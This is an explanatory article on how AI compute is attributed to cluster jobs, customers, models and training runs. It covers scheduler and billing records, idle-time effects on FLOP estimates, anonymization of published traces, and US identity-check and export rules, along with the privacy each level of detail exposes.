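# Attributing AI compute to jobs, users, models and training runs, and what each level costs in privacy

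## The levels at which AI compute can be attributed

AI compute is the processing power used to build and run artificial intelligence systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Attributing compute means assigning a measured amount of chip use to a job on a cluster, the person or company behind the job, the model that resulted, or the training run that produced the model's weights. Cloud companies attribute compute to bill customers, and researchers do it to estimate a model's energy use. Governments also have an interest because several laws set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

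An auditor with more detailed records can answer more questions, but the auditor and anyone who later obtains the records can also learn more about the companies and people who used the chips. How much detail an audit needs therefore depends on what each level of attribution can establish and what private information it reveals.

### Chips, clusters and schedulers

A server, or node, holds several accelerators, and a fast network joins many nodes into a cluster. When many people share a cluster, software called a scheduler allocates the accelerators. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two such clusters at Meta, one of about 16,000 accelerators and one of about 8,000, with eight to a node. A researcher submits a job, which is a request for a set of accelerators, and the scheduler allocates all of them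 at once because the parts of a large AI workload have to run together.

AI jobs include training, which passes data through a model and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and inference, which uses the finished weights to answer requests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into design, when researchers try out ideas; training; enhancement, which includes fine-tuning on a smaller dataset; and deployment. The same AI accelerators can be used at every stage, so a provider that knows only how many chips a customer has rented cannot tell one large training run from a dozen small ones, or from a chatbot serving users.

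### From chip-hours to FLOP

The simplest unit is the chip-hour, which is one accelerator allocated for one hour. Eight chips allocated for ten hours make 80 chip-hours. Chip-hours measure occupancy, so a chip waiting for data counts as much as one that is calculating. FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure the amount of calculation. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models trained on brain scans, reports the two separately, giving about 10,347 GPU-hours as a record of the hardware consumed and using FLOP estimates to compare models.

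Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give two ways to estimate the FLOP of a training run. One counts operations from the model's design. For a language model a common approximation is six operations per active parameter (a weight the model uses in processing a given piece of text) for each token, a token being a word or fragment of a word. The other starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

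The hardware method suits outsiders because they can apply it without knowing anything about the model. The first two terms come from billing or scheduler records, and the peak rate comes from the manufacturer's specifications. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, counts a multiplication fused with an addition as two FLOP, as chip specifications usually do. Some measuring software counts it as one, which would halve the total.

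Utilization, the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves, is the weak term. Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50% for large distributed training runs, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on Nvidia H100 chips. Some newer models come in far lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are averaged in. An auditor who assumed 40% for that run would have overstated its compute by a factor of about two. (The Beam figures also leave out recomputation, arithmetic that the chips repeat to save memory, so they understate what the hardware physically did.)

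Utilization also differs between the training stages of a single model. *EngGPT2* (2026) calculates a language model's compute by multiplying the GPU-hours in each phase by that phase's measured rate and adding the results, which gives 5.7 × 10²² FLOP from roughly 250,000 GPU-hours. The final post-training stage took 4,000 of those hours, or 1.6%, but contributed only about 0.6% of the FLOP.

Even for one run, the two units can include different things. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open language model, estimates 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter version and about 6 million GPU-hours for the main run. The GPU-hour figure omits time lost to failures, downtime and loading weights. A provider's invoice would normally include that time, because the customer held the chips throughout.

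Here "utilization" means the share of peak arithmetic. Cluster operators also use the word for how fully their machines are occupied, as in the 83% and 85% that Kokolis and colleagues report for Meta's clusters, but occupancy is a poor measure of how hard each chip was working.

### Job, user, model and training run

Jobs are the easiest level to record because the scheduler routinely logs each job's start, end and owner.

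"User" can mean either the customer or the end user. The customer is the person or organization whose account rents the chips or receives an allocation of them. The end user is the person or program that sends requests to a finished model. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A cloud company bills OpenAI as one customer, and the invoice does not identify any of OpenAI's around a billion end users.

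A training run is the whole process that produces one set of trained weights. A model is what the developer names and releases, and its compute includes every run that contributed to its weights. The total depends heavily on how far back those contributions are traced, which is a matter of convention.

These levels do not nest neatly, so compute cannot simply be added up from jobs to runs, runs to models and models to customers. Meta's research clusters limit a job to seven days, so a pretraining run of several weeks has to span several jobs. Kokolis and colleagues call such a chain a "job run". Higher-priority work and hardware failures can also break up a job run. On the same clusters, a job that stops because of a failed hardware check returns to the queue under its old number, so one job number may cover several separate stretches of work.

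Large training runs are routinely interrupted. *MoFa* (2025) reports that Meta's pretraining of the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. One failed chip can halt the entire job, which then resumes from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. An auditor who treated each job as a separate training run would mistake one very large run for many small ones.

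A training run can also span more than one cluster. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes training spread over three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, on AMD and Nvidia chips. The experiments continued training Llama models on scientific papers divided equally among the sites, so no single laboratory's job log would show the total compute.

Serving a model creates the reverse problem, because one long job answers requests from many people. The scheduler's log shows the chips allocated to the developer, but not who asked what. Developers record that separately. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, notes that Anthropic reports how many tokens each request reads and writes, and that OpenAI sets limits per organization and per model. Those records measure usage in tokens, which someone still has to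 convert into a share of the chips.

Models and training runs do not correspond one to one either. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu et al., 2026) draws on the internal logs of Kyutai, a French laboratory, for its speech model Moshi. Moshi depends on four separately trained modules. One is a text model called Helium, whose weights were used to initialize Moshi's main network, so the compute spent on Helium belongs in the history of both models. The logs list 3,534 training runs for the more innovative modules alone. Final training of the modules took less than 4% of all the compute, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14%. The main network's total compute was around 40 times that of its final training; for Helium, a more conventional design, it was about 6.5 times. "The compute used for Moshi" can therefore correctly mean either the compute for final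 training or the compute for all development, which differ by more than an order of magnitude.

The pattern extends beyond Moshi, which was novel research. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. These estimates are shares of money spent and have wide margins of error. The final runs' shares of FLOP would probably be higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

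Categorizing the remaining compute requires knowledge that the developer has but the provider generally lacks. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that frontier companies report their compute by category, such as pre-training, evaluation, experimentation, internal use of models and external deployment. It says the companies probably already track the quantities closely for cost reasons, and that the main difficulty is categorizing them.

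### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of an Nvidia H100, and runs at 40% of that rate when busy.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One training run, in three jobs | 400,000 | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning the resulting model | 20,000 | 2.9 × 10²² |
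| Other experiments | 100,000 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Serving the model to end users | 150,000 | 2.2 × 10²³ |
| Idle | 50,000 | 0 |
| Total | 720,000 | 9.6 × 10²³ |

The training run used 400,000 chip-hours, or 1.44 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. Multiplying that by 10¹⁵ and by 0.4 gives 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. If the run occupied all 1,000 chips, it lasted about 17 days and would have needed at least three jobs under a seven-day job limit like Meta's.

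The model-level figure is 420,000 chip-hours, which includes fine-tuning because it changed the weights that the developer released. Whether some of the 100,000 hours of experiments should also count is the same question that arose with Moshi. A provider with only the rental contract would count all 720,000 chip-hours, assume that every chip was busy, and estimate about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 1.8 times the true figure for the run.

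Heim and colleagues point out that a customer's total compute is an upper bound on any single workload within it, so a small enough total can rule out a large training run without further investigation. However, the accuracy of the bound depends on the assumed utilization, and the bound fails if the developer did part of the training with another provider or under another account.

The invented developer's main run takes more than three-quarters of its research and training chip-hours, far above the shares that Denain and Wu found, so for a real company the customer total would usually be a much looser bound.

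### What the records can give away

Compute providers already hold some private information about their customers before any audit begins. According to Heim and colleagues, they commonly collect names, email addresses, telephone numbers, identity documents, bank details and IP addresses. Providers also have billing records of chips and hours, and readings such as power draw and network traffic, but they usually cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A provider would therefore learn nothing new from an audit that relied on billing records, but an auditor or regulator would also receive the information.

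Besides identity, chip-hours reveal business plans. If the invented developer's hours shifted from training to serving in the fourth week, a reader of weekly figures could guess that a product was about to launch. FLOP totals reveal something of the model's design, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A rival who learned that the run used 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and that the model had 20 billion active parameters could estimate that the developer had trained on about 4.8 trillion tokens. Closer inspection risks exposing the training data and the text that users type into a deployed model.

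Who receives the records matters as much as what they contain. A provider may be the customer's competitor. Anthropic rents chips from Google and, according to Epoch AI, from SpaceX, and both companies also develop their own models. Auditors can work under a duty of secrecy, but each extra copy of a record is another that someone could steal. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worry that leaks could pass breakthroughs to rivals, and that even the fear of leaks could push developers to hurry. Disclosure to a regulator also creates a risk of surveillance. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency hoped would give government agencies access to encrypted calls. The chip was never widely used after objections over privacy and security. Publication is the hardest disclosure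 to undo because nobody can bind the public to secrecy.

The word "privacy" tends to blur two kinds of harm here. The first is to trade confidentiality, which protects a firm's plans, designs and data. The firm is a party to the audit, so it can negotiate over who sees what and put a price on the loss. The second is to the personal privacy of individuals, including the employee whose name is on a job and the user who asked a chatbot about an illness. Most of them will never hear that an audit took place. The firm's consent to disclosure does not count as theirs, and in Europe data protection law applies to their information whatever the firm has agreed.

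Within one row of the table, the level of detail can determine whether a figure reveals personal information. A total of 150,000 chip-hours of serving is a commercial secret that identifies no one. If that total is divided among the accounts that sent the requests, it shows how much each person used the model, and also when if times are attached.

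## Jobs: scheduler records in a shared cluster

A scheduler's log records who owns each job and which chips it held. Sensors on the chips measure how heavily they were used. Attributing that use to someone requires joining the two records. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* for a large academic cluster where people train models, run them over fixed datasets and serve them to live users. They were looking for wasted electricity, but an auditor would need the same join.

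The cluster has 880 Nvidia GPUs and runs Slurm, a scheduler common in research computing. The study covers 756 of the chips for 31 days in February and March 2026. Some chip models did not work reliably with the monitoring software, and the study includes none of the cluster's 44 H200 and RTX PRO 6000 chips. An auditor could still count chip-hours for those 44 chips from Slurm alone, but would have no measurements of their activity.

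### Joining the readings to the jobs

A monitoring program on each server records every chip's power draw, activity and data traffic once a second. Each reading includes the time, server name and chip number. The scheduler, Slurm, records when each job started and ended and which chips it was allocated. To attribute a reading to a job, the operator finds the job that was allocated that chip on that server at that second.

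Suppose chip 3 on server 12 draws 310 watts at 14:03:07, and job 8841 held chips 2 and 3 on that server from 13:50 to 17:20. A first lookup, by chip and time, matches the reading to job 8841, and a second lookup in Slurm gives the account that submitted it. The main fields Lei and colleagues list include the job's number and name but not the user, since their analysis needed only the first lookup.

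Each matched reading represents one second of one chip's time on one job, so 3,600 readings make a chip-hour. Lei and colleagues discarded readings they could not match reliably. The month's data came to 162 GB, and the monitoring took less than 0.05% of each server's processor time, so an operator is unlikely to refuse because of the overhead.

Operators elsewhere use variants of the same join. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examines Perlmutter, an American supercomputer that samples its chips every ten seconds. Slurm allocates whole servers there, so the team could match readings to jobs by server and time, without a chip number. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) describes a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) where monitoring starts and stops with each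 job. The two chips in a server may be assigned to different users, and Nvidia's monitoring tool does not record Slurm's job numbers, so the team had to add them afterwards.

The choice of what to discard matters more in an audit than in research. Cankur and colleagues dropped readings that matched no job, along with jobs that came from staff accounts, lasted less than three minutes or barely used their chips, which left 75,703 jobs. Those filters suit a study of typical scientific work, but an auditor who copied them would ignore staff accounts, which are the best placed to run undeclared work.

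### Chips that are allocated but idle

A job can hold a chip for hours without using it. Lei and colleagues divided the time of jobs lasting at least two hours into three states. In "deep idle", no program is loaded on the chip, perhaps because the job is still downloading a model. In "execution-idle", a program is loaded but almost inactive, with every available measure of computing and memory activity below 5% and data traffic below 1 GB per second for at least five seconds. The remaining time is active.

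| State of the allocated chip | Share of time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

The chips therefore did little or no calculation for almost two-fifths of the allocated time. If they ran at 40% of their peak rate while active and did nothing otherwise, an auditor who assumed that rate for every allocated hour would overstate the FLOP by a factor of about 1.6.

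The idle share depends on how idle time is defined. Excluding deep idle, Lei and colleagues put execution-idle at about 19% of the time a program was loaded. Counting every pause of a second or more raises that to 24%, and counting only pauses of ten seconds or more lowers it to 16%. The kind of work makes a larger difference: jobs that served live users were execution-idle for 61% of their loaded time, against about 13% for training, because a server has to keep its model ready between requests.

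Some idle time comes from the scheduler's own rules. On Perlmutter, a user who asks for one chip receives all four in the server, and the log records four. Elsewhere, users hold spare chips on purpose. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers six months of records from a cluster of 155,410 accelerators shared by 81 departments of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Departments reserve capacity for daytime traffic and equipment failures, and the resulting standby capacity peaks at about 10,000 chip-hours around midnight.

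The join already produces both allocated and active time. An audit record should keep them in separate columns, because idle hours count as chip-hours but add almost no FLOP.

### Restarts and unclear purposes

Schedulers also interrupt jobs. On the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied, Slurm can stop a job to make room for a more important one. Alibaba sells low-priority capacity at a discount, and jobs that use it can be stopped for the same reason. An interrupted job may later resume under its original job number, as on Meta's clusters.

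If a job runs on eight chips for 10 hours, is interrupted and waits in the queue for 5, and then runs for another 12, it uses 176 chip-hours. An auditor who measured from the first start to the last end would count 216, and one who used only the latest start would count 96, so the log must record every start and stop. The 176 chip-hours include any work lost because the job had not saved a checkpoint before the interruption. The auditor also needs further evidence to link separate jobs into one training run.

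A job's label may reveal little about its purpose. Lei and colleagues sorted jobs into training, serving and other groups by searching for keywords in the job records, and they warn that the groups are approximate. At Alibaba, users supply the job type and model type. Neither method would catch a false label, and a developer trying to stay below a legal compute threshold would have a motive to supply one.

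Few jobs have verified labels. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) offers 3,430 jobs of known type, whose data makes up about 2 GB of a collection of more than 2 TB. Researchers use labeled sets like this one to build classifiers that infer a job's purpose from hardware readings.

The log may also omit the jobs that would interest a regulator most. Li and colleagues exclude the pre-training of Alibaba's largest foundation models, which typically runs on dedicated clusters. The largest remaining generative-AI job used more than 2,000 high-end chips at once and over 800,000 chip-hours.

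### Splitting a shared chip

The join assigns each chip-second to one job, which works only if that job has the whole chip. When two jobs share a chip, the operator needs a rule for dividing the chip-seconds between them.

In a hypothetical case, a chat service and a training experiment share a chip with 80 GB of memory for ten hours. The service keeps a large model loaded but receives few requests. The experiment is small but computes for much longer. The two programs take turns computing for a total of five hours, and the chip is idle for the other five.

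| Program | Memory held | Time computing | Share by time | Share by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | 60 GB | 1 hour | 2 chip-hours | 7.5 chip-hours |
| Training experiment | 20 GB | 4 hours | 8 chip-hours | 2.5 chip-hours |

The experiment is the main user if the hours are divided by computing time, but the service is if they are divided by memory. Memory is the fairer basis for a bill, because the service's 60 GB kept other programs off the chip. Computing time is the better basis for estimating training compute, since holding a model in memory involves no arithmetic. Both rules also divide the five idle hours between the programs. A stricter rule would assign one hour to the service and four to the experiment, and leave the idle hours unattributed.

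The imbalance in the example is realistic. Li and colleagues found that generative models in service often fill a chip's memory while leaving its processing cores idle, and that median core activity across all live serving was only 6%. Sharing is now uncommon in the large clusters described here. Alibaba's users rarely share chips, Perlmutter allocates whole servers, and the cluster Lei and colleagues studied allocates whole chips. An audit standard could reasonably begin with whole chips and require operators to state their rule wherever they permit sharing. The problem could grow, however, because Li and colleagues see possible savings in placing complementary workloads on the same chips.

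### Jobs started by AI agents

The owner in a scheduler's log is the account that submitted the job. That account may now belong to an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task and can start jobs along the way. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents at a time were running on its main internal platform. That figure counts agents rather than cluster jobs, but at that scale "owner" needs a clear definition.

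If all the agents submit jobs through one service account, the log shows a single owner with an enormous workload. If each agent uses the account of the employee who started it, the log shows plausible human owners but doesn't show that software made the requests. If every agent has its own account, the log separates agents from people but lists thousands of owners that cannot answer an auditor's questions.

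An auditor who wants the company's total compute can ignore the problem, because every account belongs to the same company. If the auditor needs to know who authorized a particular job, the most useful record would have separate fields for the account that submitted the job, the agent that requested it and the person or team responsible for that agent. If one agent started another, the record would list the same person or team for both. Slurm already separates roles to a small extent, since the MIT records have one field for a job's user and another for the user who ended it.

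Naming a responsible employee also reduces that employee's privacy. An agent's working hours reveal nothing about anyone's private life, but the extra field would link one employee to every experiment the agent ran.

### What job records disclose

Job names are often the most revealing field because people write them for their own convenience. A name such as "clinic-chatbot-final" would disclose a product and its stage of development. A job's working directory path can contain a username and a project name. Submission times show when a person works, including at night and on holidays. A change in the number or size of a team's jobs can show that a project is starting or nearing its deadline.

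Records from the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States show how personal such data can be. *Pseudonymization at Scale* (Maheshwari, Skluzacek and colleagues, 2022) describes how two years of these records were prepared for publication. Every hour, a script had listed who was logged in, which programs they were running and the state of every job. The data covered 1,967 users and about 1.78 million jobs. In earlier work on the same data, the team had found users gaming the scheduling policies and running work on machines meant only for logging in, so records collected to study the computer could have got individual scientists into trouble.

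To protect their cluster's users, Lei and colleagues told lead researchers and other stakeholders about the study, let users set a flag to keep their jobs out of the data, and removed information that could link the dataset to a particular researcher. They did this even though their university exempted the study from ethics review on the ground that it did not concern human subjects. An audit could also notify people and remove identifying details, but an opt-out would defeat the audit's purpose because anyone with something to hide would use it.

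### What operators remove before publication

Several operators have published traces, which are records from their clusters, so that outsiders can study scheduling. An auditor's copy would not be public, but the traces show which fields operators thought safe to release and which they changed before release.

In 2011, Google published 29 days of records from a cluster of about 11,000 machines. Reiss, Wilkes and Hellerstein explain in *Obfuscatory obscanturism* that Google worried more about commercial secrets than personal privacy, because the trace contained little personal information. Google chose a single older cluster to conceal its newer hardware and the size of its fleet. It divided machine capacities by the largest in the trace, so readers saw proportions instead of actual sizes. It also replaced job and user names with keyed hashes, which are codes computed from the name and a secret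 key. Without a secret key in the calculation, anyone could compute the hashes for a list of likely usernames and look for matches. Google's later release, from 2019, covers eight clusters.

The MIT team deleted job names, working directories and the servers' network addresses. It replaced job numbers, user IDs and server names with hashes, using the same hash for the same item in every file, and did not disclose the details of the method. The team kept the submission, start and end times. Researchers have to accept a data use agreement before downloading the data.

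Alibaba has hidden different information in different traces. In a trace of training jobs from August 2023, Alibaba Cloud hid the IDs of users, clusters and tenants but included fields for the job's name and type. The 2026 trace reduces job priorities to high and low, and it uses labels such as "XPU-A" for chips not made by Nvidia to hide the company's choice of suppliers.

Consistent codes keep such traces useful. *Assessing Data Usefulness for Failure Analysis in Anonymized System Logs* (2018), a study of supercomputer logs, points out that software for detecting failures may need data on whether one user or several triggered the same kind of event. Giving all users the same code destroys that information, which an auditor would also need to tell whether one customer submitted fifty jobs.

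At Oak Ridge, Maheshwari and colleagues chose pseudonymization, which gives each person a consistent false identity, and kept a table linking the false identities to the real ones. Full anonymization would have allowed totals such as the number of jobs per day, but not totals for each user or project. The processing would have taken more than 20 hours on one server, but they cut it to about two by spreading it over many.

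The same arrangement would suit an audit. The provider would keep the table, the auditor would work with the codes, and the provider would reveal a name only when a job needed explaining. The auditor would still have to check a sample of the table, because the provider could otherwise split one customer across several codes.

### Re-identifying people and firms

The evidence that outsiders can identify people or companies from a cluster trace is indirect. In the most specific example, from Reiss and colleagues, a reader could have identified Gmail in Google's data, although its name was hidden, by matching a spike in failed tasks to the date of a publicized outage. Daily and weekly patterns can also distinguish one type of service from another. Rescaling the resource figures gives only weak protection, because many programs use exactly one processor core, and a reader can infer the rescaled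 value of one core from the resulting peak in the data. Google knew this and accepted the risk when it released the trace.

Research on other kinds of log suggests similar privacy risks. *Privacy and Confidentiality in Process Mining* (2021), which covers records of processes such as hospital treatment, reports that most public research logs contain many cases with a unique sequence of events. In a linkage attack, someone who already knows a few facts about a person can use them to find the matching case. *NVision-PA*, a study of the commands that people type on computing clusters, cites earlier work that was more than 90% accurate at detecting intruders on stolen accounts. That work compared behaviour inside a system and did not identify anyone in a published trace, but it suggests that habits remain recognizable after names are removed.

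AI training jobs look especially exposed to linkage because developers publish many details about them. Suppose a paper reports a model trained on 256 chips for 11 days in March. A trace that keeps times and chip counts may contain only one such job. A reader who finds it learns its owner's code and can use that to find every other job the owner ran, including unpublished ones. Hashing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker never has to reverse the code.

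Rounding the times and chip counts or giving each owner a new code every month would make such matches harder, but either change would also make it harder for an auditor to follow a long training run. An auditor bound to secrecy could receive the exact times and persistent codes while the public received only the coarser version.

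## Customers: cloud billing records and identity checks

A developer that rents a whole cluster may run its own scheduler on it. The developer then keeps the job records, and the cloud provider has the customer's account, the bill and any data from its own monitoring. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that this information is enough for providers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, as banks do in enforcing money-laundering law. Under their scheme, providers would record how much compute each customer used, check customers' descriptions of their work against those records, and cut off customers who broke the rules. Providers would also have to protect the models they host from theft. The scheme covers only customers with enough chips to train or serve the most capable models.

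### What a provider knows about its customers

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five classes.

| Class | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
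| Node | Activity of a chip's cores, memory traffic | Some providers do | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Billing data is the most reliable class but doesn't show who the customer is, only how much they used, and identity data is the easiest class to fake. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing from the stricter checks that banks make on risky clients. These can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

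The classification is based on the privacy policies of large and small providers and on interviews from late 2023 and early 2024. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and bills for usage, so an auditor would have to examine each provider's method before relying on its bills.

Providers cannot see the workload class, partly because their own terms generally bar them from looking at customer data without permission, unless they must do so to keep the cluster running or comply with the law. Some also sell confidential computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look.

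The provider's access to the node class depends on what the customer rents. If the provider manages the server through a layer of software beneath the customer's own, it can measure the chips' activity from there. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server, but the provider still controls the network and can measure power, so it keeps access to the cluster class.

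Billing records and identity checks don't work as intended when the developer owns the chips, because there is no independent supplier and no invoice. Heim and colleagues propose treating a company's internal use like a customer's, but they warn that a provider and developer with shared interests have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections and direct inspections.

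### Two ways to estimate a compute budget

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute budget" for the amount of computing a customer could have done with its rented chips, and they estimate it in two ways. They calculate a theoretical budget from the bill, using the hardware formula from the first section and an assumed utilization. They calculate an empirical budget from measurements, which can include how long each core was active, counter readings from the chip, memory traffic and power draw. Power draw does not rise in proportion to calculation, so it needs calibrating for each type of chip.

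The invented developer from the first section rented 1,000 chips for 30 days and used 400,000 of its 720,000 chip-hours for one training run. An auditor could estimate the largest possible run in several ways:

| Basis of the estimate | Chip-hours | FLOP | Multiple of the true run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill, every chip at its peak rate | 720,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 |
| Bill, 40% utilization | 720,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
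| Measurements, idle time removed | 670,000 | 9.6 × 10²³ | 1.7 |
| Measurements, serving also removed | 520,000 | 7.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 |
| The run itself | 400,000 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 1 |

The customer's total is an upper bound because every chip-hour that went into the run also appears on the bill. But the estimate that assumes 40% utilization could be too low, for example if the customer spent nearly all its hours on one run and reached 50% utilization. Only the estimate at peak rate is an upper bound in every case.

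That estimate of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is crude, but it is only about one-fortieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold that US rules used in 2023. The auditor could therefore conclude from the bill alone that this developer did not cross the threshold with this provider.

Measuring the chips would improve the estimate only from 1.8 to 1.7 times the true figure, and it would create a detailed record of the customer's activity. The improvement would be larger on a cluster that was idle as much as the academic one Lei and colleagues studied. To remove the serving hours as well, the provider would have to tell serving from training, which it can do only imperfectly from hardware readings.

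Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computing, since a total passes a threshold only late in a run. The invented developer's chips perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at 40% utilization and would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A customer with a hundred times as many chips would need about a month, and the provider could see the higher rate on the first day.

### How many chips 10²⁶ FLOP requires

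As an example of scale, Heim and colleagues state that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. They do not give the peak rate they used, but the other numbers imply it. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

An H100's peak is close to 10¹⁵ when it calculates with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. On that assumption,

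10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 38,000 chips.

An earlier estimate by two of the same researchers supports the higher peak. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, calculated that 48,000 H100s could do the job in 60 days at 40% utilization, which implies a peak of almost exactly 10¹⁵. They estimated that this would cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

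The difference matters if a provider converts the threshold into chip-hours to screen its bills. The 60,000-chip figure corresponds to about 130 million chip-hours and the corrected one to about 82 million. A provider that screened at the higher number could miss a customer that had already crossed the threshold. It would also need a separate figure for each type of chip, because newer chips do more computation in an hour.

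Heim and Egan recommend warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. Identity checks would begin at the threshold, and the provider would cut off any customer that did not complete them. But by then the customer could already have finished the run. Starting the checks at the first warning would leave time to act on the results.

### US rules on identifying customers

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, adopted part of this approach. It required developers to report their own largest training runs and companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a cluster of that size has about 100,000 of them, and a company could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on a much smaller one. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report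 any foreign customer that used their services to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The department proposed a rule to carry this out in January 2024. According to Asia Financial's *US Plans New Rules for Cloud Firms*, providers would have had to meet minimum standards for identifying foreign users and certify their compliance every year. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that providers should be responsible for knowing which of their biggest customers were training the biggest models. But the identity checks would have covered every foreign customer of US cloud infrastructure, whatever the customer used it for. Foreign resellers would have had to make the same checks.

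The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting foreign training runs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 possible mechanisms, still cites the revoked order as the precedent for identity checks on cloud customers, and cites no finished rule. The paper rates the use of billing records as "currently deployable" and identity checks a grade below, as "near-term".

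Export controls have since become the main source of customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them for the Commerce Department, had long advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export. In October 2023 it barred shipping advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly mention rented access. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them in Southeast Asia.

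In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that included a program for approved data centers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the same document that introduced new controls on remote access.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a license, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License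 Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the values it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 chips, a conversion that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits to TechCrunch. At 34% utilization, 750 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the new rule covers far smaller customers than the 2023 order did. Because the limit applies to capacity, regardless of time, a data center operator needs to know how many chips a customer can use and who owns the customer, but doesn't need to count chip-hours or FLOP.

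Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, as well as customers of any nationality that train or provide models for such companies. A cloud bill identifies the customer but not the customer's clients, so the data center will depend largely on customers to declare whom they train or provide models for. If a data center refuses to give its supplier information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

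Knowing who receives the bill may not be enough to identify who uses the compute, as the case of Megaspeed shows. This Singapore-based company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and US authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, requested records from Nvidia in May 2025 and sent agents for on-site checks. It also reports that the new rule makes overseas data centers identify their "end users". In export law, these are the companies that use the chips, not the people who type questions into a chatbot.

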